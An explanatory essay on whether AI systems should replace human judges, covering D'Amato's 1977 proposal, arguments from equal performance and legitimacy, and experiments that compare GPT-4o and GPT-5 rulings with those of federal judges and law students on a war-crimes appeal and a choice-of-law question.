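# Should AI Replace Human Judges If It Can Judge as Well?

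## What it would mean to replace a judge

Replacing human judges with artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that a computer system, instead of a person, decides some or all of the disputes that come before courts. Lawyers were debating the idea in the 1970s. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and analyse language, have since made it a practical matter. As of late 2026, general-purpose LLMs can read the papers of a complicated international appeal and return a coherent ruling that follows precedent, as Posner and Saran found in *Judge AI* (2026). The American Arbitration Association offers a system that drafts whole awards in documents-only construction disputes for a human arbitrator to check and issue, according to Meliniotis in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026). No country has put an AI in a judge's place, according to the international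 review of court practice in *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026). The paper also cites an official denial from Estonia, which news reports had credited with building a "robot judge".

### The work of a judge

Suppose a tenant sues her landlord for the return of a $1,500 deposit. The landlord says she ruined a carpet, but she says it was threadbare when she moved in. The judge has to find the facts, which here means deciding whom to believe. Then the judge interprets the law and applies it. If a statute lets landlords keep money for damage beyond "ordinary wear", the judge must decide what that phrase means and whether the damage to this carpet goes beyond it. Some questions have no single legal answer. If the statute allows a penalty of up to twice the deposit against a dishonest landlord, any amount up to that limit is lawful, and the judge's freedom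 to choose among them is called discretion. The judge usually gives reasons, and makes an order that binds both sides. If the landlord ignores an order to pay, the state can take the money from him.

That list leaves out much of a judge's daily work. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Buckland draws on his experience as a part-time criminal judge in England to add the many small decisions that keep a trial running, including the care of the jury. He also recalls a Lord Chief Justice telling new judges not to lose sight of their humanity, which Buckland takes to mean that life experience, as well as legal training, shapes discretion.

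The distinction between fact and law matters a great deal for automation. Finding facts may require reading a witness's demeanour and allowing for faulty memory. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh treats fact-finding separately from legal argument because he suspects that good fact-finding software would be much harder to write. In Posner and Saran's experiment, the model and the judges all received a statement of agreed facts, so the experiment compared only their legal work.

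The mix of tasks also varies with the setting. At a trial, a judge, sometimes with a jury, hears the evidence and finds the facts. In appellate review, a higher court examines whether a lower court decided correctly, mostly on points of law and using written materials. Neither a defendant at trial nor the parties to an appeal can opt out of the result. Appellate work is the closest fit for a language model because appellate judges read and write text.

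A mediator is a neutral third party who helps the parties reach a settlement but can't impose one, so either side can refuse. An arbitrator makes a binding decision, but is a private decision-maker whom the parties have agreed to accept. Once they have agreed, they lose the freedom to refuse. Meliniotis notes that English courts will generally enforce an award, with exceptions such as fraud, lack of jurisdiction or a material breach of natural justice (the basic rules of fair procedure). So a person who distrusts machines can leave a mediation run by an AI, or avoid an AI arbitrator by not signing the contract, but a criminal defendant has no comparable way to avoid a judge.

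### Four degrees of automation

"AI in the courts" covers arrangements that differ in how much of the decision remains with a person.

1. AI gives information, and the judge decides. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in the United States, has asked LLMs about the meaning of key terms in cases before him, as Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, reports.
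2. AI drafts. The system writes some or all of the opinion and may propose the result, but nothing takes effect until a person adopts it. The construction arbitration system works this way. So does the practice that Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, call "simulated judgments", in which the human judge keeps control of the decision and responsibility for it.
3. AI decides, subject to human review. The ruling takes effect unless somebody brings it before a person who can change it.
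4. AI decides finally, and no person can change the ruling.

What separates drafting from deciding subject to review is the result when no human does anything. An unread draft has no legal force, while an unreviewed AI decision binds the parties. For that reason only the last two arrangements replace the judge's decision. (A judge who signs every draft unread has in practice moved from drafting to something else, whatever the court's rules say.)

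England already has an example of a machine decision with human review. When a defendant in an online money claim admits the debt but asks for time to pay, a computer sets the instalments by a formula. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Deputy Head of Civil Justice* explains that a rule committee chose the formula, and that anyone dissatisfied with the order can apply to a judge, who is free to reconsider the whole matter. The example is limited evidence about replacing judges, because the computer took over a task from court staff, who applied a formula with no discretion under the old paper system.

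Saying that an AI "decides" a case is shorthand. Posner and Saran point out that LLMs produce answers by a process closer to prediction or calculation, but they keep the ordinary word because they don't expect it to mislead readers. In law, a system decides a case when a legal rule gives its output the force of a ruling.

### D'Amato's computer

The first detailed treatment of replacement, D'Amato's *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977), long predates LLMs. D'Amato imagined a computer that holds all of a jurisdiction's statutes and precedents. Researchers would read the reported cases, code the relevant facts of each, and record who won, with +1 for the plaintiff and −1 for the defendant. The computer would then run a multiple regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome, and score any new set of facts. A score of −0.77 would mean that the defendant wins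 comfortably, and a score near zero would mean that the precedents are divided. People would still find the facts. Lawyers for both sides could type in what they hoped to prove, see the same score, and often settle.

D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, based this on two assumptions he called bold. One was that legal theorists had made the law completely determinable, so that existing law yields an answer even in the hardest case. The other was that the computer eliminates discretion and always gives the same decision on the same facts. Current LLMs are not that consistent. When Posner and Saran later reran GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with the same settings, 24 of 100 rulings came out differently.

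He proposed starting cautiously, with procedure, jurisdiction and choice of law (which state's law governs a dispute that crosses state lines), because litigants spend heavily on these questions and a mistake does limited harm. Criminal cases would be the worst place to start, partly because American juries have a disputed but real power to acquit against the law, and a computer that must follow the law cannot provide that safeguard. Higher courts might review every case that scored between −0.05 and 0.05. Where public policy might override precedent, the computer would decide first and a judge would have the final say, which corresponds to AI deciding subject to review.

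D'Amato also described drawbacks. Precedent would stop developing, since each new decision by the computer would only repeat the pattern of the old ones. Legislatures or higher courts would have to make any changes, and their new statutes and rulings would go into the program. People might feel that the law had become inhuman if computers ruled on the merits of their claims, and a machine without empathy might reach bizarre results. He weighed these drawbacks against the benefits of saving time and money and appearing more impartial.

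D'Amato conceded that one argument for computer therapists does not carry over to judges. Most people's real choice in psychotherapy, he argued, was between a computer and no therapist at all, because therapists are expensive. He saw no such gap in the courts, because the parties do not pay the judge and small claims typically depend on disputed facts instead of difficult law. Yet small claims are where people most often propose to start using AI judges, and D'Amato's observation suggests that an LLM's skill with legal texts helps least with the hard part of those cases.

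### The argument from equal performance

The modern case for replacement does not need D'Amato's assumption that the law is fully determinable. It needs only a comparison with the people who do the job now. Volokh, whose test for AI judges is whether their opinions persuade expert readers, thinks that Americans should be open to amending their constitutions if AI judges one day offer "equivalent justice at much lower cost and with much greater speed". Sir Geoffrey Vos, as Master of the Rolls one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, has predicted programmes able to "decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges", in a speech that Wiggin's *AI and justice from a tsunami of claims to robot judges* quotes. Written out in steps, the argument from equal performance runs:

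1. In some class of cases, an AI decides as well as the human judges who decide them now.
2. The AI costs less or takes less time.
3. The purpose of judging is to reach good decisions.
4. A decision-maker whose decisions are as good as a judge's has an equally good claim to bind the parties.
5. So, in that class of cases, the law should allow the AI to replace the judges.

A critic can deny any of the four premises, and the denials are quite different in character.

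It is hard to establish that an AI judges "as well" as a human, because most legal rulings lack the later fact that often settles who was right about a medical test. Posner and Saran conclude that no objective standard exists for saying whether their model or the human judges decided better. In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they ask whether the benchmark should be the behaviour of human judges or formal compliance with the law.

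The choice of benchmark reflects an old dispute about what judges do. Formalism is the practice of deciding cases by legal rules and precedents alone, or the view that favors it. Legal realism is the view that policy, morality and circumstances beyond the legal rules influence judges, and some realists add that they should. Lon Fuller's 1949 story of the Speluncean explorers illustrates the difference. Men trapped in a cave kill and eat one of their party to survive, and then stand trial for murder. One judge, Keen, looks only at the legal materials and finds them guilty, while another, Handy, considers the practical consequences and would free them. A formalist would think highly of an AI that always sided with Keen, but a realist would find it obtuse. This disagreement matters in practice because the models in Posner and Saran's experiment mostly followed precedent more strictly than 31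 federal judges had.

A finding of equal performance is also limited to the question and the cases tested. *Man and machine* (2026) separates three questions: whether an algorithm's predictions are valid, whether it does better than judges working alone, and whether judges do better with its advice. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. A good result in one class of cases does not necessarily carry over to another, and it may not last. Posner and Saran would consider AI for disputes that mechanical rules can settle, where society agrees on applying those rules mechanically, but they warn that such agreement can end.

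**Cost and speed.** Hasday (2025) treats the whole debate over robot judges as a trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. If AI is as accurate as human judges, the trade-off is easy, provided that AI really saves time and money. Human review and checking the system as the law changes both reduce those savings. Reducing delay is probably a better reason to replace judges than saving on their salaries. Buckland reports over 60,000 outstanding cases in the Crown Courts of England and Wales at the end of 2022. But these courts try serious crimes, where D'Amato expected the strongest resistance to computers.

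Many lawyers reject the view that judges exist only to produce correct outcomes and that how they produce them matters only as a means. In a common-law system, a judgment can also become a precedent, an earlier decision that later courts must follow or may treat as persuasive. An AI that matched today's judges case by case could therefore still leave the law worse off if it never developed the law. Meliniotis objects more fundamentally that adjudication is a practice in which a responsible person hears the parties, answers their arguments and stands behind the result, so a machine that produces a correct output has not adjudicated. A defender of replacement can reply that hearings and reasons are valuable because they lead to better decisions and help losing parties accept them. The disagreement is then over whether anything would be missing if a machine achieved both effects.

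**Legitimacy.** A retired judge who sits in the public gallery and reaches the right answer in every case binds nobody. Accuracy alone therefore does not give anyone the right to bind people, although premise 4 implies that it does. Legislatures or constitutional amendments could easily close part of this gap by conferring the office on an AI, as they confer it on people. Volokh accepts that replacing judges would generally need such authorisation.

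Avery doubts that this would be enough. He observes that people are content with a successful operation whether a surgeon or a robot performed it, but law's authority may depend on human participation and deliberation. If it does, an identical text from a machine might not be law in the full sense. He recognizes that defining law as a human practice would assume the conclusion, so he turns to how people respond. In his analogy, if an object looked exactly like an apple but nobody who picked it up thought of it as food, an observer might conclude that it was not an apple. The analogy is weaker than the worry behind it, because responses to institutions change with familiarity. An argument based on how people react to AI-made law today would lose its force if they came to treat it like any other law.

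### Two kinds of objection

An objection to AI judges is performance-dependent if it would no longer apply once the AI stopped making certain errors. Invented citations are a clear example. An LLM that cites nonexistent precedents to support a ruling should not be deciding anything, but this objection no longer holds once the LLM stops inventing them. Meliniotis opposes AI tribunals but expects objections based on current malfunctions to be short-lived.

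A performance-independent objection would stand even if the AI's decisions were as good as a human judge's. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, offers one that is "not contingent on them making mistakes". Suppose a court orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. He wants a normative rationale, meaning the reasons that justify the order. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that the only true explanation a system that works by correlation could give is that certain patterns in its data go together with such orders, which does not even attempt to justify making Tom pay. The objection would hold even if the machine predicted a good judge's decisions perfectly. Its weak point is the premise that any such system can only ever offer correlation.

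We can sort most objections to AI judges by imagining a machine whose rulings match a good judge's word for word and asking whether the objection remains. But some terms, such as "transparency," cover both objections that would remain and objections that would not. Avery counts transparency among the "easy" problems, those with at least an imaginable solution, because engineers can build audit trails and explanation tools. Meliniotis holds that a machine's opacity differs in kind from a secretive judge's, because no person can answer for the machine's output. Better tools would address Avery's concern but not Meliniotis's.

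An objection that survives the test may still be unsound. Some legal scholars hold that judges in a democracy must be open to the same treatment they give others, and an AI judge will never be a defendant. Better rulings would not change that, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that the requirement serves further purposes that a system of AI judges might achieve in other ways. Even a sound objection can be outweighed. D'Amato considered the loss of human contact a real drawback of computerised justice, but thought few litigants would miss it when the question was which state's law applied.

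## A war-crimes appeal decided by judges, students and language models

The first premise of the argument from equal performance is that, in some class of cases, an AI decides as well as human judges do. Published judgments are a poor test of this premise, because no two real cases have the same facts and the outcomes may have been in a model's training data. Posner and Saran therefore used a case that human judges had already decided under controlled conditions. It came from the work of the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who had made their materials available.

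### The appeal

The case comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court that tried crimes from the wars of the 1990s. Momčilo Perišić was the highest-ranking general in the Yugoslav army for much of the Bosnian War. He organised personnel and arms for the Bosnian Serb army, which carried out the Srebrenica massacre, and he knew that it was committing war crimes. In 2011 the trial chamber convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. The appeals chamber reversed the conviction in 2013 because it held that the law required help "specifically directed" at the crimes, and Perišić had directed his help at the general war effort.

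In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) turned this appeal into an experiment. They asked American federal judges to imagine sitting on the appeals chamber and to uphold or reverse the conviction. Each judge worked alone at a computer for at most 55 minutes, with a statement of agreed facts, a brief from each side, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier decision of the appeals chamber. The only issue was whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) later gave the same appeal to judges in China. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, they explain that the researchers chose a foreign tribunal because few domestic judges know its law, which let the researchers swap one precedent for another without arousing suspicion.

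The precedent was one of two things that varied. Some judges received the tribunal's *Šainović* decision, which held that specific direction is not required and so supported the conviction. Others received *Vasiljević*, which defined aiding and abetting as help specifically directed at a crime and so supported reversal. Both were real decisions but weak precedents. The definition in *Vasiljević* was a passing remark that the outcome did not depend on, and *Šainović* concerned an officer who belonged to the same organisation as the people who committed the crimes.

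The defendant also varied. Ante Horvat, a Croat, expressed deep regret for the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, ridiculed the tribunal in public and showed no remorse. Their acts during the war were equivalent, and neither man's later attitude was relevant to the legal question.

Crossing the two factors gives four versions of the case. In two of them, the precedent and the defendant's character favour the same result, so a formalist and a realist should lean the same way. In the other two, the formalist and the realist should differ. If the precedent supports conviction, Horvat should lose before a formalist but have some hope before a realist. If the precedent supports reversal, Vuković should do better before the formalist.

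### Thirty-one judges and ninety-one students

Spamann and Klöhn detected no effect of the precedent on the judges' decisions. The defendant's character had a large effect, and the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors the researchers surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, but never the defendant's character.

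Judges rarely agree to take part in experiments, so researchers often use students instead. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, tested this substitution by giving the appeal to 91 students from elite American law schools. The students' results were "diametrically opposed" to the judges'. Their decisions followed the precedent and showed no significant response to the defendant's character. They also went through the documents in a different pattern. The results showed that students cannot stand in for judges in research on legal reasoning.

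### One hundred rulings from GPT-4o

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the appeal 100 times, 25 times in each version. They told the model it was an appeals judge at the tribunal and asked for a ruling with a one-paragraph explanation. They set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to a moderate value so that the rulings could vary. GPT-4o could take in at most 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and the trial judgment alone had about 229,000. The model therefore first summarised the trial judgment and the precedent, then ruled using these summaries and the full text of everything else.

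A hundred runs of one model differ only by chance, so they are not equivalent to a hundred judges, who differ because of their lives and convictions. Posner and Saran therefore treat their significance tests as measures of how consistently a single model responds to a change in the case.

The table shows the percentage of each group that upheld the conviction. The percentages are rounded and calculated from the differences and effects that Posner and Saran report.

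| Version of the case | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |

The main result is in the third row, where Horvat is remorseful and the precedent is against him. GPT-4o upheld his conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time. If the model and the judges had the same underlying tendency, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The students upheld the conviction 91% of the time, close to the model's rate. In the other three rows, GPT-4o and the judges were within 16 percentage points of each other, and none of the differences was statistically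 significant.

However, GPT-4o usually upheld convictions even when the precedent supported reversal. It did so about 76% of the time, compared with 98% when the precedent supported conviction. The students were more willing to reverse. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards upholding convictions, perhaps because its training text reflects the fact that appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review.

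In the corrected version of the judges' data that Posner and Saran used, judges upheld Vuković's conviction about 37 points more often than Horvat's. Nearly all of that gap comes from cases with a precedent for conviction, where judges upheld Vuković's conviction every time and Horvat's 40% of the time. With a precedent for reversal, the figures were 88% and 83%. This pattern is odd if judges were swayed by sympathy, because a judge who wanted to free Horvat would have found it easiest when *Vasiljević* offered a respectable legal basis for reversal. Yet judges freed him far more often when the precedent favored conviction. Posner and Saran call this result anomalous and suggest that the small sample may explain it. The same caution applies to the 60-point difference between the defendants, because it depends on the same 40% figure.

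**Reasons.** Posner and Saran thought the three groups' written explanations were similar in clarity and sophistication, but their contents differed. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its rulings, compared with 61% for judges and 63% for students. It cited the statute in 76%, compared with 34% and 46%. It never discussed policy (the ruling's effect on future behaviour), while 16% of judges and 63% of students did. The judges wrote the shortest explanations, averaging 93 words against the model's 145, and adjusting for length narrows the gap between them in citing precedent.

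Three of the 31 judges reversed the conviction but gave reasons suggesting that they meant to uphold it. Posner and Saran found no such mismatch in the model's 100 rulings. Judges deciding real cases have more time and usually a clerk to catch such slips, so the 10% rate probably overstates how often this would happen in court.

### Attempts to make the model judge like a human

If GPT-4o's formalism were only a default setting, a suitable instruction might change it. Posner and Saran tried several.

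They first asked the model to predict how 25 judges would vote on the appeal, in case a system built for prediction was better at predicting than at deciding. It forecast 18 votes to uphold in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. The forecasts apparently reflected an assumption that most appeals fail, and they barely changed with the precedent or the defendant.

Next they told the model that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should too. The model then acknowledged Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt. Its average distance from the judges shrank slightly, from 0.21 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical rates of upholding. This was because the instruction weakened the influence of precedent; sympathy still had no significant effect. A model can therefore agree more with human judges overall without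 coming any closer to deciding for their reasons.

The most revealing attempt used Fuller's story of the cave explorers. After reading it, GPT-4o predicted that Keen and a second formalist judge would uphold Horvat's conviction, and that Handy and a second realist would reverse it. So the model could describe how a realist might reach a different result. But when Posner and Saran told it to decide the case itself as a realist, it upheld the conviction every time. It had picked up only the vocabulary of realism, and discussed the social and political effects of the ruling to show why the existing rule was a good one.

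One instruction did produce a statistically significant response to the defendant's character, which was irrelevant to the appeal. When told to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, GPT-4o responded to this difference between the defendants and also gave precedent even more weight. Posner and Saran describe this as more like a human judge. But they also report that the model was more likely to uphold the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the reverse of what the human judges did. On average, its decisions were about as far from the judges' as before.

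Posner and Saran explain this persistence by what they call the official story. Judges' opinions present each outcome as the product of legal rules, and textbooks repeat that account, so a model trained on these texts learns how judges say they decide. Training it on more opinions might not help, because the judges in the experiment never wrote that sympathy influenced them. *Silicon Formalism* also suggests that developers may have built in guardrails that favour the rule of law. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither shows that a model trained for the purpose would behave the same way.

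### Newer models

The January 2025 working paper by Posner and Saran concluded that "Judge AI is a formalist judge, not a human judge." For the final version, which appeared in 2026, they repeated the experiment with six other models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, each at two temperature settings, and with GPT-4o at two further settings. In 12 of these 14 repetitions, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions came from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and in one of them the model was erratic and tended to do the opposite of what the precedent supported.

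Some models described as closer to the students still differed from them considerably. GPT-4o differed from the students by 0.11 on average. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that could read all the documents in full, differed from them by 0.33 and from the judges by about 0.6, which is roughly how far from the judges a model would be if it followed the precedent in every run. So the strongest model in the set seems to have taken a stricter formalist approach than even the students. GPT-5 later did the same on an everyday choice-of-law question, following the law in every run.

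Some of the newer models, unlike GPT-4o, also responded to the defendant's character. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model, favoured the sympathetic defendant at both settings, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated him more harshly at one setting and showed no effect at the other. The cues about character appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word, and it mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work when told to consider sympathy. This is hard to reconcile with Posner and Saran's suggestion that the cues were subtle and that the summaries given to GPT-4o had probably stripped them out. It seems more likely that sensitivity to character varies from model to model without much pattern. If so, a court's choice of supplier might affect whether remorse helped a defendant.

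### How far the results reach

The precedents were persuasive, not binding. A formalist still has reasons to follow them, since they offer independent legal analysis and consistency is fair to the parties. But a judge who read *Šainović*, thought it wrong or distinguishable, and reversed Horvat's conviction broke no rule. The tribunal's appeals chamber had required specific direction in Perišić's case in 2013 and rejected the requirement in *Šainović* the following year.

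Liu and colleagues tested 48 Chinese judges, giving some of them a third, stronger precedent, which was Perišić's own successful appeal with the names and some details changed. Of those judges, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those who received the weak precedents. The result is striking because Chinese courts may not cite ordinary precedents, and most of these judges did not mention the one they had read. It suggests that the American judges' indifference to weak precedents is a poor guide to how they would treat a precedent that closely matched the case.

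*Judges in the Lab* reports on a larger study, in which 299 judges from seven countries, including the United States and China, decided the same kind of appeal with weak or strong precedents. Across the whole group, the effect of precedent was barely detectable and was estimated to be smaller than the effect of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics. This makes it harder to dismiss the American result as chance in a sample of 31 people. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, a review of the field, Holste and Spamann (2025) report that the few experiments to measure the influence of law directly have found it "puzzlingly weak". They also warn that when much of the variation in judges' decisions remains unexplained, law could account for it as easily as anything else. For example, a judge who ignores the precedent may have found the wording of the statute more convincing.

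The time limit may have mattered less than it seems. The Chinese judges used about 22 minutes on average, well under the limit. Nobody could have read a trial judgment of some 164,000 words in an hour, but the briefs linked to the important passages, and judges in real cases don't read everything either. The judges in the experiment did, however, lack colleagues to argue with, whereas an appeals chamber deliberates as a panel. A colleague might well have asked a judge what Horvat's work after the war had to do with the definition of aiding and abetting.

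The experiment is also limited by its use of a single dispute in an unusual field, with agreed facts and one clear question, so it cannot support a general claim about AI judges. The defendants, Horvat and Vuković, differ in nationality as well as in remorse and attitude to the court. When judges treated Horvat more gently, they may have been responding to his regret, or they may have found it easier to convict a Serb of crimes in Bosnia. The experiment cannot show whether their response was humane or prejudiced.

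### Is the model the worse judge?

Posner and Saran reject the possibility that GPT-4o is simply a better judge than the humans. Their main argument is that the model decides like law students, and nobody thinks students are better judges than professionals, so the model is a worse judge than the professionals. Posner asked "Would you want law students to be judges?" in a 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

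Most people would not, but their reasons may have little to do with this task. A student has never run a trial, weighed a witness's evasions or seen what happens to people after a sentence, but the task required none of that experience. The students' votes are evidence that the model judges badly only if students are worse than judges at deciding a point of law on agreed facts, and the experiment did not settle whether they are. A learner driver may keep to the speed limit more strictly than an experienced one, and it would be strange to call that a fault just because experienced drivers are better overall.

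The models also resemble the students less than the argument requires. GPT-4o and the students voted alike, but most students discussed policy and the model never did. And if Gemini 3 Pro follows precedent much more than the students did, then the stronger models no longer decide like students, and a critic who still considers them worse judges must explain what is wrong with the decisions themselves.

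The argument still has some merit. Judges start out as law students, and if they become less attached to weak precedents with experience, they may have learned something about when precedents deserve to be followed. But they may instead have learned that nobody will check their reasons, and we can't tell which from their votes alone.

Formalists object that the judges let something irrelevant decide whether a man stayed convicted. Two defendants gave equivalent help to armies that committed equivalent crimes, and their chances depended on whether they were sorry afterwards. *Heart Versus Head* (2015) notes that judges' oaths require them to put aside their feelings towards litigants. The judges' silence about sympathy also supports the formalist view, because they could have defended it in writing if they thought it a proper reason. Formalists can also cite an algorithm that predicted which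 defendants would flee before trial better than New York judges, many of whom considered matters that the state's bail law excluded. Their underlying worry is that judges who may set the law aside when they dislike the result are making law without having been elected to do so.

The reply is strong on sympathy but weaker on precedent. The precedents were not binding, so the formalist cannot fault a judge merely for departing from one. The formalist has to object that the departures varied with the defendant's character.

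Realists answer that legislatures and earlier courts can't foresee every case, and that judges keep the law tolerable by bending a rule when it would produce an absurd or cruel result. On this view, as Posner and Saran put it, the apparent weakness of human judges "is actually a strength". Public confidence in courts may depend on this flexibility. Posner and Saran add that judges with different outlooks try different approaches to hard cases, and that having a single model decide every case would remove this variety. Colby's article *In Defense of Judicial Empathy* defends a role for judges' feelings.

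This is plausible as a general claim about judging, but much less so as a defence of these 31 judges. A realist needs to explain why freeing Horvat was the better result. Horvat's regret is a poor explanation, because it does nothing for the people harmed by the forces he supplied. The law already has a place for remorse. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out that judges must consider an offender's background at sentencing. Mercy towards Horvat could have taken the form of a shorter sentence. Realism also doesn't explain why judges were more lenient towards him when the precedent was against him, or justify any part that nationality may have played. Even if good judges sometimes depart from rules, this experiment gives no reason to think that these judges did so well.

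### Performing as well, by which standard?

Without an objective standard, Posner and Saran's results can be read in different ways. If the standard is following the precedent, the students did best, GPT-4o came next and the judges did worst. If the standard is agreement with experienced judges, GPT-4o fell short in the one version of the case where the two schools should differ most sharply, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse still because it followed the law more closely.

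*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the sentences chosen by models and judges, using the judges' average sentence as the benchmark because the correct one is unknown. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. If judges' errors are random, averaging removes most of them and the benchmark is sensible. But averaging keeps any error that judges share. In the war-crimes appeal, a model measured against the average judge would score better for treating Horvat more leniently than Vuković, whether or not that was right.

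Some comparisons do not require a theory of judging. Neither formalists nor realists want a judge whose reasons contradict the ruling, and by that test GPT-4o did better than the humans. Both also expect more reversals when the defendant is sympathetic and the precedent favours him than when neither is true. The rate of upholding was lower in the first situation by about 16 points for GPT-4o, 17 for the judges and 32 for the students. By this second test, the model did roughly as well as the judges, and the students did better than either. These numbers prove little because there were so few judges in each group. But the comparison shows that "as well as a judge" can have a definite meaning without agreement on what judges are for, though only in cases where formalists and realists want the same thing.

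That leaves a smaller class of cases than the first premise might suggest. Posner and Saran would consider giving minor, rule-bound disputes to AI, but even then they suggest that judges review the results, much as judges now review government agencies' decisions. Their earlier summary of the research, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), argued that AI should support human judgment and not try to reproduce it in full.

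Where the theories diverge, using human judges as the standard raises another problem. An AI that matched the judges perfectly would let a defendant's character affect the result but write opinions that mentioned only the law, as the judges did. People tolerate this mismatch in human judges, partly because they can only suspect it in any one case. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting a machine deliberately designed to decide on one set of reasons and publish another. But an AI that gave its real reasons would have to say that it had freed Horvat because he was sorry, and a higher court would probably reverse the decision.

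## GPT-5 and 61 federal judges on a choice-of-law question

The war-crimes appeal was an unusual case, and its precedents were not binding. Choice of law is more ordinary, and D'Amato had proposed it as a good place to start using computers as judges. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann gave a choice-of-law question to 61 American federal judges. Posner and Saran later gave the same materials to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and compared the results in *Silicon Formalism*.

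### The car accident

Beatrice Parker suffers severe injuries in a car that her friend Gary Rogers is driving. A court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judge then steps down, and a replacement must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the damages. Nebraska law would give Parker the full amount. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 when the judges took part in 2017 and 2018.

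After the accident, Rogers moves to Wyoming or South Dakota, where the case goes to court. Wyoming has a firm rule that the court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a flexible standard, and its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann interpreted South Dakota's precedents to mean that this is the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident.

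In every version of the case, the accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska and both parties lived in the other state, so the Wyoming rule and the South Dakota standard always led to opposite results. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic, using details such as a job as a paramedic or a history of drug dealing. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide one of the eight resulting versions, with a memorandum from each side and the full text of the legal sources.

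*Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, the researchers' own summary, published by Lutzi (2023), explains that they ran the experiment because critics had predicted that flexible standards would let judges favour plaintiffs and that firm rules would make decisions more predictable.

### What counted as correct

GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs. The judges did so in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges showed a statistically significant response to sympathy. GPT-5 got the same perfect score when Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment. They also checked whether the study was in its training data. GPT-5 could not identify the source of the materials and several times wrongly attributed them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

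"Correct" here means the result that Klerman and Spamann assigned to each version before anyone decided it. They could assign one because a court had already found the facts, leaving a single question with two possible answers. They also reversed the facts between versions, so a judge who always preferred one state would be right only about half the time. Few real disputes are this simple, because the parties usually disagree about the facts, and remedies such as a prison sentence vary by degree.

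The table shows how often the judges and GPT-5 chose the law that the design required.

| Court and facts | Required law | Judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, accident in Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming, accident in Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota, parties lived in Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota, parties lived in Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |

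Of the 61 judges, 48 had the South Dakota version, and Posner and Saran are not sure that it has a single right answer. Under its standard, courts consider where the injury happened and where the parties lived, and the materials even let judges give some weight to which state had the better law. The other 13 judges had Wyoming's firm rule, and 10 of them decided correctly. Two of the three who departed from the rule relied on a public policy exception.

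However, 14 of the judges' 26 departures from the South Dakota standard were mistakes rather than exercises of discretion. In each, the judge said that the parties lived in different states, overlooking that the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened. Even if the other 12 were all lawful, counting them as correct would raise the judges' overall score only to 72%. GPT-5 therefore did better than the judges, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

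The judges did worst in South Dakota when the parties had lived in Kansas. In that version, following the design meant cutting Parker's damages by two thirds. Overall, the judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the design called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought the cap unjust and avoided it when the law was flexible enough to let them, but the sample is too small to be sure. GPT-4o, the older model from the war-crimes experiment, made the same choice as these judges in 21 runs. Seven of the resulting opinions included the fact that Nebraska had no cap, which none of the 17 judges who made that choice mentioned.

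### Treating like cases alike

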